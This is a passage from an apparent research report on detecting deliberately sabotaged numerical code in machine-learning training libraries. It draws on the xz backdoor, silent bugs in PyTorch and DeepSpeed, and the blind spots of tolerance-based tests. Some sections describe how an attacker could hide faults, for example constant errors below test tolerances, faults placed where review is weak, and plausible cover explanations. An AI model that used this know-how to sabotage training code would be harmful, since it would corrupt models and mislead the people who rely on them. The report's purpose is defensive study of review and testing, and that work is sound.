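In their comments, the judges were suspicious of needless complexity, such as copying data into an elaborate structure when a simple loop would do, and this seems a useful habit for reviewers. They also found error checks that looked sensible but had no effect because of a one-character mistake, so it is worth testing that a check works. A reader would find Åkesson's fault by looking up what an ordinary-looking name meant in each file. Some compilers can compare definitions across files and warn about a mismatch.

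Running the code would also help. Åkesson's program misread its data every time, so its similarity scores would usually differ from those of a correct version. A tester who compared only the final yes-or-no answers might miss the difference. The runner-up's program gave sensible scores on ordinary data, so a tester would need to try extreme values to expose it.

The Underhanded C contest did not measure how often reviewers catch malicious code, because its judges knew that every entry was malicious. NTI's *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies* explains that they also rewarded code for being short, readable and plausibly deniable. Entrants wrote the whole program and could choose its design. Somebody altering an established training framework has less freedom, because they have to work with existing code and tests, but they also have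 far more code in which to hide a fault.

### The xz backdoor

Reviewers can only find faults in code they look at. In early 2024, a trusted maintainer of xz, a compression tool found on most Linux systems, released two versions with a backdoor that could have let an outsider into a machine through SSH, the standard program for remote logins. Most of the malicious code was in the project's public repository, disguised as compressed test files. The script that activated it was only in the release archives, which Linux distributions download to build the software. As Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) points out, someone reviewing the repository would have seen nothing wrong.

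The engineer Andres Freund found the xz backdoor through its side effects. SSH logins on his test systems were using too much processor time, and Valgrind, a tool that detects memory errors, was reporting errors in xz's library. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, measured a failed login at about 0.8 seconds with the backdoor and 0.3 seconds without it. By then the first affected version had been out for about five weeks, but few distributions had adopted it outside pre-release versions.

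The person who had added the malicious files responded to the Valgrind errors by changing the code and discussing the supposed fixes on mailing lists. Freund thought this made it more likely that the person was involved than that someone else had taken over their computer. A contributor in this position can offer an innocent explanation for a warning sign, and others have reason to believe that explanation.

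A project can automatically check whether a release archive differs from the public source. The slow logins were a lucky clue, caused by the backdoor searching the running program's memory for the function it was meant to replace. A malicious numerical patch need not do any extra computation. For example, multiplying a gradient by the wrong constant takes no longer than multiplying it by the right one, and it causes no memory errors.

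### Reviewer load and AI review

AI coding tools are increasing the number of patches that people have to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output of merged pull requests within a year. The data covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

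The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of human reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests. The share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at around half. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

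A reviewer may read a patch carefully and approve it without comment, so these figures don't prove that people were missing more faults. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that this measure misses many kinds of defect. It would miss an unnoticed numerical fault, since nobody would know to reverse the change that caused it.

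The company gave its engineers unlimited access to AI tools, so the effects may be smaller elsewhere. PyTorch still requires a human approval, but a reviewer can approve without commenting. If reviewers respond to a heavier load by spending less time on each patch, the experiments and the Chromium OS data both suggest they will catch fewer faults.

AI reviewers took over much of the work at the company, where the share of pull requests that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. These figures measure coverage, not how many faults the AI reviewers found or how often they objected to good code. A project that wanted to rely on AI review for numerical code would need to know both, preferably from a test on GPU kernels and derivative formulas with known faults.

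AI reviewers could have an advantage because a project can tell them to check the arithmetic in every patch, and they won't run short of time. Asking people to look for a particular kind of problem made a large difference in Braz and colleagues' second experiment, though an AI model may not respond in the same way. A model may also overlook the same mistakes when it reviews code as when it writes it, which would be a particular concern where AI tools write most of the patches.

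False alarms could be a serious problem because malicious patches are presumably very rare. Suppose one of the 2,995 commits in PyTorch 2.14 had been malicious and an AI reviewer had wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless ones. The maintainers would have had to look into about 150 false alarms to find at most one malicious commit. They could check the warnings much faster if each came with evidence, such as an input for which the new code and a reference implementation gave clearly different answers.

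## Honest numerical bugs that went unnoticed in machine-learning libraries

Machine-learning libraries contain many silent correctness bugs, which are unintended faults that give wrong results without warning. Some passed review and automated tests and stayed in use for years. The same faults could have lasted as long if someone had written them on purpose.

### How many silent bugs researchers have found

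*Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021) gives an early count for Keras, the part of the TensorFlow framework that many users program with. From 1,168 closed reports labelled as Keras bugs, the researchers found 77 bugs that developers had confirmed and fixed, that others could reproduce, and that did not stop the program. In one, a small model scored 100% after training but only 50% after the user saved and reloaded it. Tambon and colleagues point out that users who get a strange result without an error message may assume the mistake is in their own code.

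The most detailed recent study, *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), covers PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile. The researchers found 2,542 closed issues mentioning torch.compile on PyTorch's GitHub page from April 2023 to April 2025. They excluded 581 feature requests or questions, 379 issues that did not concern a bug in torch.compile, and 1,329 reports of crashes or other visible problems. Removing unconfirmed reports, duplicates and bugs without a clear cause left 116 silent correctness bugs.

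Li and colleagues also looked at 296 issues that the PyTorch team had marked as high priority in the year to April 2025. Silent correctness bugs in torch.compile accounted for 57 of them (19.2%), almost as many as its crashes did.

Some of the bugs appear only after a model has run several times, so a test that runs it once would pass. The compiler records a model's operations and reuses the compiled version on later calls, as long as its checks detect no relevant change. In one bug, a model should have returned the next number in a list each time it ran, giving 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7. The compiled model returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 because the compiler failed to detect a change in the model's internal counter.

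Li and colleagues then tried five existing tools that automatically generate test programs for compilers. They used the 77 bugs that had an identifiable fix and they could reproduce on ordinary hardware. They counted a bug as found if one of a tool's tests failed before the developers' fix and passed afterwards. The two best tools found 12 bugs each, and all five together found 26, or 33.8%.

| Where the bug was | Bugs | Bugs the tools found |
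|---|---|---|
| Translating operators into lower-level code | 33 | 17 |
| Handling tensors that share memory or have an unusual memory layout | 22 | 6 |
| Recording or reusing a model's operations | 15 | 0 |
| Elsewhere, such as precision or compiler settings | 7 | 3 |

The tools often tested a faulty operator without using the inputs that trigger its bug. Of the 16 operator bugs they missed, 13 each involved a single operator that at least one tool had covered, but triggering the bug required a boundary value or an extreme number. A project that tests every operator may therefore still have many undetected bugs.

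The 33.8% detection rate applies only to this benchmark, which contains only bugs that people had already reported. Some of those reports may have come from users of these same tools, which would inflate the rate. Different settings or longer runs might also have changed it.

Li and colleagues built AlignGuard, a tool that uses an AI model to modify existing tests so that they imitate the circumstances of past bugs. They applied it to 341 of PyTorch's compiler tests. The original tests all passed, but the modified versions exposed 23 new bugs. PyTorch's developers confirmed all 23 and marked 14 as high priority. In some cases, then, a small edit to an existing test was enough to expose a serious bug.

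*LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes TransFuzz, a tool that takes a past bug report, finds functions that do a similar job, and writes tests for the same mistake in them. It found 31 silent bugs in PyTorch, 23 of which had been there for more than three years. Comparing CPU and GPU results, a common way to test numerical code, would have exposed only one of the 31.

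Those figures overstate the problem for numerical code, because Zhang and colleagues define silent bugs broadly. The three-year figure mostly describes faults that would not have changed a model's arithmetic. Seven of the 31 bugs were wrong or misleading messages, and only one was a wrong gradient. Two of the four listed as wrong outputs were functions that misreported whether a feature was available.

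### The loss-averaging error

The best-known recent numerical bug in language-model training involved gradient accumulation. When a batch of examples doesn't fit in a GPU's memory, the program splits it into micro-batches, computes a gradient for each, adds the gradients and updates the model once. *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability* (muellerzr, 2024) explains that four micro-batches of 8 examples should give the same result as one batch of 32.

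In many frameworks they did not. The correct loss divides the total over all tokens by the number of tokens:

L = (S₁ + … + Sₖ) / (n₁ + … + nₖ),

where k is the number of micro-batches, Sᵢ is the summed loss of micro-batch i, and nᵢ is its number of tokens. The faulty code averaged each micro-batch separately and then averaged the results:

L′ = (S₁/n₁ + … + Sₖ/nₖ) / k.

This is the same error as in the earlier example with 10 tokens on one GPU and 30 on another. Every token should have a weight of 1/40, but the faulty formula gives each of the 10 tokens 1/20, twice the correct weight, and each of the 30 tokens 1/60, a third less than the correct weight.

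The two formulas agree when all the micro-batches have the same number of tokens. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) attributes the bug to developers reusing pretraining code for fine-tuning, in which the examples vary in length. In pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, programs pack the text into equal lengths, so a reviewer would have been right to approve the code's formula for that use.

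The bug became widely known in October 2024, when the developers of the training library Unsloth published a fix in *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024). Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) credits the initial report to a user called bnjmn_marie, and says that losses did not match between runs with and without gradient accumulation. Somebody may have noticed the bug much earlier, because Plushcap's summary of the Unsloth post, also titled *Bugs in LLM Training*, dates the first identification to 2021.

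The error remained in some libraries after it was publicized. Limozin and colleagues found it in early versions of verl, a reinforcement-learning library whose developers fixed it in November 2025. Their 2026 paper reports that two other training frameworks, OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory, still had it about a year and a half after the Unsloth post.

### The gradients that DeepSpeed lost

Limozin and colleagues also found a more damaging bug in DeepSpeed, a framework that splits training across GPUs. To save GPU memory, DeepSpeed can keep the optimiser's data in main memory and let the CPU update the parameters, which requires the GPU to send its gradients to the CPU. A patch from September 2024 put the copying instruction in a branch that ran only for the first micro-batch. The GPU still added up the later gradients correctly, but the total never reached the CPU. With eight micro-batches per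 update, seven eighths of the data would have had no effect on the model.

Training still worked to some extent because the gradients that arrived were correct. These runs also used the Adam optimiser, which divides each gradient by a running measure of its recent size, so gradients that are all too small by the same factor hardly change its step size. The main harm was probably that each update used far fewer examples than the user intended.

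Limozin and colleagues discovered the problem when they compared frameworks. They fine-tuned the same model on the same mathematics data using OpenRLHF, which relied on DeepSpeed, and verl, which did not. They then repaired the two bugs one at a time:

| Training code | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 |
| Only the loss averaging repaired | 49.1 |
| Only the DeepSpeed bug repaired | 53.4 |
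| Both repaired | 54.0 |
| verl | 53.8 |

Fixing the loss averaging alone raised scores by 0.8 points, about as much as they varied between runs with different random seeds, so people would be unlikely to discover that bug from final scores. The DeepSpeed bug lowered scores by about five points, and the reported gradients were much smaller than those in verl. But a user with only one framework would not have known what size to expect.

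The bug also distorted published research. Several groups had proposed new methods that mix supervised fine-tuning (training on worked solutions) with reinforcement learning (training on the model's own scored attempts), and reported that these beat the usual procedure of doing one after the other. Limozin and colleagues argue that the bugs had weakened the baseline in many of these comparisons. With correct code, the usual procedure scored 57.0 on mathematics benchmarks, against 53.2 for the best of the new methods. Bugs were not the only cause, since one paper had used poor training settings for its baseline.

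Earlier researchers had seen a symptom of the bug, but they reported that Llama-3.1-8B could not follow a long set of instructions and gave it a simplified version. After correct fine-tuning, the model followed the full instructions without difficulty. Limozin and colleagues suspect that the earlier models were undertrained. A weak result has many possible explanations, and a fault deep in a shared framework is rarely the first one researchers consider.

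DeepSpeed's developers accepted a fix that moved one function call outside the branch. The bug had been in the code for about a year and a half.

### Random numbers

Compilers try to remove instructions that do nothing useful, and setting a random seed can look like such an instruction because it returns no value that the model uses. In at least one of the bugs that Li and colleagues collected, torch.compile removed the seed-setting instruction. Zhang and colleagues found that several functions for setting GPU seeds did not work properly in compiled code, and AlignGuard found three more faults with random numbers. In one of those three, the compiled program used a different random-number generator from the uncompiled program, but only for tensors that were above a small size and stored in an unusual memory layout.

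A model affected by such a bug still gets random numbers, but not the ones the user asked for. Often the only harm is that the run is hard to repeat. The bug matters more when different parts of a program need to share the same random choice.

During training, the reinforcement-learning library verl-omni randomly chooses a window of steps for each sample the model generates, and all the samples on one GPU are supposed to use the same window. Seeding the random-number generator separately for each request gives each sample its own window instead. A check that the numbers were random would not detect this mistake. *Common Pitfalls*, in verl-omni's documentation, compares two runs that differed only in whether samples shared a window. With a shared window, the average score rose from 0.82 to above 0.85, and the run was still stable after 181 steps. With separate windows, the score fell from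 0.78 to 0.62 and the run lasted 28 steps. The difference is large, though there was only one run of each kind.

Honest updates also change random numbers frequently. Argonne National Laboratory maintains its own copy of TorchTitan, a framework for large training runs. The laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026) reports 46 updates from the original project in seven weeks and warns that any of them could have shifted the random numbers. After each update, the laboratory runs 50 training steps and checks for any difference in the loss, gradient size or peak memory use. If there is one, staff search for the change that caused it. Without a test like this, a harmful change to the random numbers could easily pass as a side effect of an honest update.

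### Precision

One of the precision bugs in torch.compile converted an intermediate result to fp16 in a calculation that included a tangent. The tangent function can turn a tiny rounding error into a large one. For example, the tangent of 1.57 is about 1,256, but the tangent of the nearest fp16 number, 1.5703125, is about 2,067. On most other inputs, the conversion would have made little difference. At least one of the five testing tools found this bug by generating a calculation that exposed it.

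Precision can also depend on settings far from the arithmetic code. Li and colleagues describe bugs that arose because torch.compile passed the C++ compiler GCC an option that lets it rearrange floating-point calculations. The compiled programs rounded differently from the uncompiled ones, and some calculations with large values became unstable. The formulas in PyTorch were correct, so someone who reviewed only the formulas would have missed the cause.

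Large training runs have similar problems. *ATTUNE* (2026), a paper on using AI agents to make language-model training faster, lists settings that its system blocks because they cause known faults. One of them turns off an optimisation called gradient-accumulation fusion. This should affect only speed, but on some models it also rounds gradients to bf16 before they are added to a running total stored in fp32. A gradient of 1.003, for instance, is added as 1, so the total is less accurate than its fp32 format suggests.

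Several other faults on the list appear only at particular sizes or with particular ways of splitting a model across GPUs. With more than 32 examples in a micro-batch, one tensor exceeds 2³¹ (about 2.1 billion) elements and a normalisation operator overflows. With one way of splitting the model, the loss is correct at the first step and goes wrong only after the first update, so a test that checked only the model's initial output would have missed the fault.

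### Compiled and uncompiled training

Training the same model with and without the compiler is a good way to find compiler bugs, and it can also expose bugs elsewhere. On PyTorch's forum, in *Model only converges when wrapped in `torch.compile`*, a user described a model that trained properly only when compiled. The user had marked part of the code with `torch.jit.script`, an older PyTorch tool, which was computing wrong gradients. `torch.compile` apparently ignored that marking and so avoided the bug.

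Experts can need days to find the cause of a numerical difference. PyTorch developers at Meta and IBM noticed that compiled and uncompiled training gave different results, and one cause involved the attention step. PyTorch's *Maximizing Training Throughput* says that the teams needed a few days of intense debugging to remove the differences. They then confirmed the result by training a 1.4-billion-parameter model four times, on 100 billion tokens each time. Few users could run such a check after every update.

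Li and colleagues' most dramatic example is OLMo, an open language model. They write that a bug in torch.compile kept its training from converging on a good result, but the PyTorch report they cite is titled "OLMo in-loop evals change with torch.compile() in 2.7.0". In-loop evals are tests run at intervals during training. Their scores could have changed because the model itself was worse or because the code that runs the tests was faulty. The case is good evidence that a compiler bug altered the developers' measurements, but weaker evidence that it ruined the training.

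### From honest bugs to malicious patches

Honest bugs prove that wrong arithmetic can get into important training code and stay there, but they don't show how often reviewers let it in. The studies of machine-learning libraries count only faults that got through review and were later found, so they cannot give a catch rate like the one Wu and Lu calculated for the Linux kernel.

An attacker can choose where to put a fault, which makes malicious patches harder to catch than the average honest mistake. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of faults in one half of the code and 30% in the other. They would catch 60% of accidental faults spread evenly across the code, but only 30% of faults that an attacker always put in the second half. Real attackers would not know these figures and might choose badly, since even Wu and Lu were wrong about one of their own three patches.

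An attacker caught adding the loss-averaging error could also excuse it by pointing out that several respected projects had made the same mistake. The surveys could include malicious faults without anybody knowing, since the researchers sorted bugs by technical cause and did not investigate motives. There is no evidence that any of the bugs was deliberate.

On the other hand, an attacker has to submit a change, which gives reviewers something specific to examine. Reviewers never had that chance with some honest bugs. The loss-averaging formula was correct when developers wrote it and became wrong when they used it for a different purpose. Its survival is better evidence of how people reuse code than of how well they review patches.

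The records contain only bugs that somebody found, so they probably understate how long faults can last. The 23 PyTorch bugs that were more than three years old when TransFuzz found them would presumably have lasted longer without it. A well-hidden malicious patch would be among the faults least likely to appear in any survey.

Some honest bugs, however, may have lasted only because hardly anyone ran the affected code. All 23 of the torch.compile bugs in low-level code generation needed extreme values or unusual boundary cases. An attacker who wants to damage many training runs has to alter widely used code, where more people might notice the problem. Wide use offers limited protection, since the DeepSpeed bug went unnoticed in a standard method of saving memory. It also offers less protection against an attacker with a single target, who could alter code that the target uses but few others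 do, such as an unusual way of splitting a model across GPUs.

Results from artificial bugs need similar caution. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) presents a tool that checks a model before training begins. On 191 models that were not used to develop it, the tool detected 78% of the faults that Gwardys inserted. It also found a real bug in timm, a library of image models, where the prediction for one image depended on the other images in the batch. It did this by replacing one image with a copy of another and checking whether the predictions for the rest changed. But in two collections of real silent bugs, Gwardys found that only 3 of 28 and 3 of 18 were of a kind that any such check could detect. A high score on inserted faults may mean mainly that the faults suited the tool, and an attacker would try to avoid such faults.

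Finally, the survival of honest bugs is little evidence about whether an attacker could make a model fail in a specific way, because an honest bug doesn't have to produce any particular effect. The DeepSpeed bug made models worse at mathematics, but nobody had chosen that effect or needed it to be reliable. A similar result could be enough for an attacker who only wants to waste a competitor's time, but causing a specific failure requires much more control over the outcome.

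## Why tests allow small numerical differences, and what those allowances hide

Machine-learning libraries rely heavily on differential testing, which runs new code and a reference implementation on the same inputs and compares the outputs. These tests allow for rounding by accepting any difference up to a set limit, called the tolerance.

### The pass rule and its default limits

PyTorch's comparison function, `assert_close`, accepts an output if every element satisfies

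|actual − expected| ≤ atol + rtol × |expected|.

The absolute tolerance, atol, is a fixed amount. The relative tolerance, rtol, is a fraction of the expected value. As of April 2025, the documentation for PyTorch's *torch.testing* gave these defaults:

| Format | rtol | atol | Largest accepted difference when the expected value is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| fp64 (64-bit) | 0.0000001 | 0.0000001 | 0.0000002 |
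| fp32 | 0.0000013 | 0.00001 | 0.0000113 |
| fp16 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.00101 |
| bf16 | 0.016 | 0.00001 | 0.01601 |

Rounding a number to bf16 changes it by at most about 0.4%, so the 1.6% limit allows roughly four worst-case roundings. A comment beside these values in PyTorch's source code refers to an analysis of logged test results. The developers therefore seem to have considered how much the results of non-malicious code differ, which is a separate question from how much error a training run can tolerate.

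For small numbers, atol matters more than rtol. If the expected fp32 value is 0.001, the allowed error is about 1% of it. If the expected value is 0.00001 or less, an output of zero passes. Gradients can be this small, so gradient tests need either larger values or a smaller atol. PyTorch's helper for generating test inputs draws floating-point numbers evenly between −9 and 9 by default, which often avoids the problem but leaves very small inputs largely untested.

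By default, the function also checks that both outputs have the same number format, but this check doesn't show which formats the code used for intermediate results. If a tester turns it off to compare a bf16 output with an fp32 reference, the function uses the larger of the two formats' tolerances.

PyTorch describes its default tolerances as strict and encourages users to adapt them. Its own tests can set different tolerances for particular operators, number formats and devices. NVIDIA's BioNeMo software for biological models has a comparison function with both tolerances set to 0.0001. For an fp32 value of 1, that function accepts a difference about 18 times as large as PyTorch's defaults allow.

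### A constant error among random ones

Suppose a GPU kernel wrongly multiplies every output by 1.005, and a test compares its bf16 output with an accurate reference. If the correct values are just above 1, the mistake adds about 0.005 and rounding changes the result by at most 0.004. The total error stays below 0.01, so every element passes the 1.6% limit.

The mistake shows up in the average difference. Rounding moves some values up and others down, so the errors mostly cancel over many independent elements. If the rounding errors are spread evenly between −0.0039 and 0.0039, their standard deviation is 0.0078/√12, or about 0.0023. The standard error of their average over 10,000 independent elements is then 0.0023/√10,000, or 0.000023. The faulty GPU kernel's average difference is about 0.005, which is more than 200 standard errors from zero and too large to plausibly be due to chance.

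An element-wise test misses this because no difference is large individually. Tightening the limit can cause false alarms, because a single element over the limit fails the whole test. If ordinary rounding pushed one element in a million over a tighter limit, the test would fail about 63% of the time on a tensor with a million independent elements. Developers therefore need looser element-wise limits for larger tensors, even though an average over more elements is more precise.

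The figure of 200 standard errors assumes that rounding errors are independent and have no overall bias. Real errors often share a cause. A softmax program might round the sum in its denominator once and then use it for a whole row, which shifts every output in that row in the same direction. With n elements whose errors have standard deviation σ and an average correlation of c, the standard error is

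σ × √((1 + (n − 1)c)/n).

With 10,000 elements, a correlation of only 0.01 makes the standard error ten times as large, so the same fault stands out by about 22 standard errors instead of 220. That is still easily enough to detect the fault, but a stronger correlation could hide it.

Multiplying by 1.005 moves positive numbers up and negative numbers down, so a plain average of the differences could come out near zero. A tester can instead divide each difference by its expected value before averaging, leaving out expected values close to zero. A tester can also estimate the factor directly as Σ(actual × expected)/Σ(expected²), which should be close to 1.

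Tests of the average miss faults that affect only a few elements. A 10% error in one element out of 10,000 moves the average by about 0.00001, less than half a standard error, but an element-wise test catches it. The two kinds of test work best together.

Some common measures ignore constant factors. PyTorch's *Fix fp16 precision and cos sim correctness* describes switching its compiler's fp16 tests to cosine similarity, which compares only the direction of two lists of numbers. Element-wise comparison with an fp32 baseline had rejected outputs that matched an fp16 baseline, so the number format probably caused the mismatches. Cosine similarity stopped these false alarms, but it would also give a perfect score to an output exactly twice the correct one.

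### When an error grows and when it cancels

A constant error of 0.5% can be serious or harmless, depending on the rest of the model. If 50 layers in a row each multiply their output by 1.005 and nothing rescales it, the final output is about 1.28 times the correct value (1.005⁵⁰). Independent random errors of 0.5% would typically add up to only about 3.5% (0.5% × √50).

Most language models contain normalisation layers, which divide a group of values by a measure of their overall size and so almost completely cancel a factor shared by all of them. Softmax cancels a constant added to every score, but not a constant factor. For the scores 1 and 3, the second output should be 0.8808, but it becomes 0.8818 if both scores are 0.5% too large.

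In plain gradient descent, a gradient that is 0.5% too large has the same effect as a learning rate that is 0.5% too high. The Adam optimiser removes most of that effect, as it did for the undersized gradients in the DeepSpeed bug. So a fault that a test detects at 200 standard errors may do almost no harm to a model.

Small differences can also grow quickly without any obvious constant factor. In the forum post *Numerical Discrepancy Between torch.nn.attention.flex_attention and F.scaled_dot_product_attention*, a PyTorch user compared two versions of attention whose outputs differed by about 0.001 in the first layer and by 0.3 to 0.5 by layer 12. The user asked whether this was normal rounding or a bug, and what tolerance to use. A test of the whole model would need a very loose limit to accept such differences, so testing each layer separately on identical inputs is better.

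### Honest rounding that spoiled training

Rounding errors don't always cancel. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (Qiu and Yao, 2025) investigated a failure that users had reported for more than two years. When Qiu and Yao trained a small GPT-2 model with FlashAttention in bf16, the loss suddenly exploded after several thousand steps. They traced this to the attention calculation in the second layer. Rounding to the nearest number is unbiased on random data, but here the data had a pattern that made the errors mostly positive. The errors also accumulated because they pushed the model's parameters in similar directions at each step. Calculating one intermediate result in fp32 kept training stable.

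Chen, Dong and colleagues found a related problem in FlashAttention-3, a newer version (*Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention*, 2026). They trained a 450-million-parameter model on 50 billion tokens. Everything looked normal for the first half of the run, but then the size of the gradient grew a thousandfold. The final loss was 0.2 nats (the usual unit for language-model loss) higher than in an otherwise identical run with fp32 attention.

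Attention compares a query, a list of numbers for one token, with the keys of other tokens to produce scores. For each query, the gradients of the scores should sum to exactly zero, so whatever the keys have in common cancels out of the query's gradient. Rounding the score gradients to bf16 leaves a small remainder. Chen and colleagues give an example in which four keys all have 65,536 as their first number, and the score gradients are about 1.0029, −1, −0.0029 and 0. In bf16, 1.0029 rounds to 1, so the sum is −0.0029 instead of 0. Multiplied by 65,536 and by attention's scale factor of 1/8, this remainder gives a gradient of −24 when it should be 0.

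The same remainder would hardly matter with small keys. Chen and colleagues point out that developers validate such GPU kernels on random, well-behaved inputs, whereas keys can become very large late in training. After they fixed another known rounding fault, the typical error in the query gradient was still 219%. Restoring the zero sum cut the error to 0.34% but made each training step 4.7% slower. A test that used queries and keys saved from late in a real run would have been much more likely to expose the problem.

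These were unintentional rounding errors in correct formulas. They show that a developer can't assume an error is harmless just because it is about the size of one rounding. A signed-average test might well have flagged the errors that Qiu and Yao found, and the flag would have been justified.

### What differential testing missed in published GPU kernels

Vu and Tan (2026), in *RACER*, examined 2,408 GPU kernels from 41 GitHub repositories with a tool that compares programs as exact algebraic expressions. They found 82 bugs in 23 libraries, 76 of them previously unknown. Library developers or independent contributors have confirmed 41 of those 76. Vu and Tan sorted the bugs by the main reason a test could miss them, assessed which ones an ideal differential test would find, and ran NVIDIA's compute-sanitizer, which looks for memory and synchronisation errors.

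| Why a test could miss the bug | Example | Bugs | Ideal differential test | compute-sanitizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random inputs rarely trigger it | A function returned 0.5 instead of 0, but only for an input of exactly 0.5 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| It depends on something the test doesn't vary | A sum started from whatever number was already in memory | 11 | 0 | 4 |
| It affects memory that the test doesn't compare | A GPU kernel wrote 4,096 values into space for 64 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
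| The error is below the tolerance | A variance calculation added a small constant instead of subtracting it | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Other reasons | A GPU kernel that encodes word positions paired the wrong numbers | 52 | 40 | 11 |

Vu and Tan judged that a test would find only 47 of the 82 bugs even if it had an independent reference, the settings that trigger each bug, and time to try every possible input. They reached this figure by considering each bug, not by running such tests, and they don't claim that no test could find the other 35. For instance, a tester could fill memory with unusual values before running the code, which would expose some bugs that depend on leftover data.

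For a project with limited time, the 40 bugs in the last row are perhaps the most useful part of the study. An ordinary comparison with the right settings would have exposed them. The existing tests missed them because they skipped the relevant code, left out the comparison or repeated the same faulty logic. Only 6 of the 82 bugs (7%) were hidden mainly by the tolerance.

As with the earlier surveys of accidental bugs, that share may not hold for malicious patches, and it excludes bugs that differential testing had already caught.

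### The InstanceNorm sign error

One of the six bugs below the tolerance was in FlagGems, a library of GPU kernels for language models. Its InstanceNorm operator rescales values using their variance, v. The program stores r = 1/√(v + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. To recover the variance later, it should calculate

v = 1/r² − ε.

The faulty code added ε instead, which gave v + 2ε. It then used this value to update a running average of the variance.

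Suppose v is 1 and ε is 0.00001, a common setting. The code recovers 1.00002 instead of 1. If the running average starts at 1 and gives the new value a weight of 10%, as is usual in PyTorch, the average becomes 1.000002 instead of 1. This error of 0.000002 is well within PyTorch's default fp32 limit of 0.0000113, so a test of one update passes.

Several simple changes to the test would expose the bug:

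- After ten updates with the same data, the running average would be off by 0.000013, just over the limit.
- In fp64, the first update would already exceed the limit of 0.0000002 by a factor of ten, provided the GPU kernel supported that format.
- With ε set to 0.1, the first update would be off by 0.02.

The harm depends on the variance, v. The error is negligible if v is 1, but if v is 0.00001, the running average settles at 0.00003, three times the right value. A model that normalised its data with this average after training would produce outputs about 29% too small at that point.

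The bug clearly shows that a wrong formula can pass a test, but it seems unlikely to ruin a training run. Vu and Tan suggest that the error could compound over millions of steps and eventually make training fail. However, the weight of old values in a running average shrinks with each step, so the error levels off at 2ε however long training lasts. These averages are also normally used after training, not to calculate the training gradients.

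### Comparing errors with those of the ordinary version

PyTorch's compiler benchmarks use a stricter method for some comparisons. They calculate a reference result in fp64, then measure the root-mean-square error (RMSE, the square root of the average squared difference) of both the compiled version and the ordinary version against it. The compiled version's error may be up to about three times the ordinary version's, plus a small allowance. Yang's *Misc accuracy improvements on minifier* added a test intended to show that this method works better than fixed absolute and relative tolerances.

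The method gives a long bf16 sum a wide limit, because the ordinary version is also inaccurate, and gives a simple operation a narrow one. It still wouldn't catch the constant 0.5% error in the earlier example. The ordinary version's RMSE there is about 0.0023, and the faulty version's is √(0.005² + 0.0023²), or 0.0055, which is only 2.4 times as large. Squaring the differences removes their signs, so a separate check of the signed average is still worthwhile.

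Running the new code itself in higher precision often reveals more. Going from bf16 to fp32 makes rounding errors about 65,000 times smaller but doesn't change a factor of 1.005, which would cause an error more than 400 times the default fp32 limit. However, many fast GPU kernels work only in low precision. Others have separate code for each format, so an fp32 test can't rule out a fault in code that only bf16 uses.

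Testers can also choose inputs deliberately. A function that changes its behaviour at 0.5 needs a test at exactly 0.5, and attention needs tests with large keys and very uneven scores. These tests take little effort and would expose faults that no change to the tolerance could.

### Patches that loosen a tolerance

A new patch can also raise a test's tolerance, and reviewers may pay little attention to a changed number in a test file. PyTorch's *fix accuracy failure for a few models*, from mid-2024, dealt with six models that had failed the compiler's accuracy benchmark during training:

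| Model | Compiled version's error | Ordinary version's error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| sebotnet33ts_256 | 0.09441 | 0.02971 | 3.2 |
| DebertaForQuestionAnswering | 0.01803 | 0.00537 | 3.4 |
| gluon_inception_v3 | 0.02798 | 0.00730 | 3.8 |
| mobilenetv3_large_100 | 0.29754 | 0.05205 | 5.7 |
| yolov3 | 0.01278 | 0.00246 | 5.2 |
| timm_efficientdet | 0.00096 | 0.00009 | 10.7 |

The developer raised the tolerances or allowed a larger ratio for small tensors, and wrote that they did so only where they thought there was no real fault. They couldn't reproduce five of the six failures on their own machine. Their explanation is plausible because the efficientdet tensor had only two elements, so the ordinary version could easily have come unusually close to the right answer by luck. PyTorch's *test_utils.py* now includes a test of the larger ratio for small tensors.

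The sebotnet test is harder to dismiss because it had started to fail around 5 June. Something had presumably changed, and the patch doesn't identify what. The cause may have been harmless, but the looser limit also applies to every later change that affects the model.

A related PyTorch patch, *pass acc test if ref is NaN*, let an accuracy test pass when the errors of both the compiled and ordinary versions were NaN. Failing the test in that case did not show that the compiled version was worse. But when both errors are NaN, the test has not checked whether either version is correct.

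Bohutyn's *Raise XPU tolerances for bf16 ResNet & BotNet TorchBench* gives better evidence for a similar change on Intel's graphics processors. One model's failure also occurred on ordinary CPUs, which made a fault specific to Intel's graphics hardware less likely. In another model, Bohutyn found that the difference came from splitting a normalisation step into smaller operations. Turning off the splitting brought the output back within the limit.

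A project could ask for this kind of evidence whenever someone loosens a tolerance. The author should identify the operation responsible and show that the difference shrinks in higher precision. Putting the new tolerance in a separate patch from any change to the arithmetic would also let reviewers test the new arithmetic against the old limit first.

### AI-written GPU kernels

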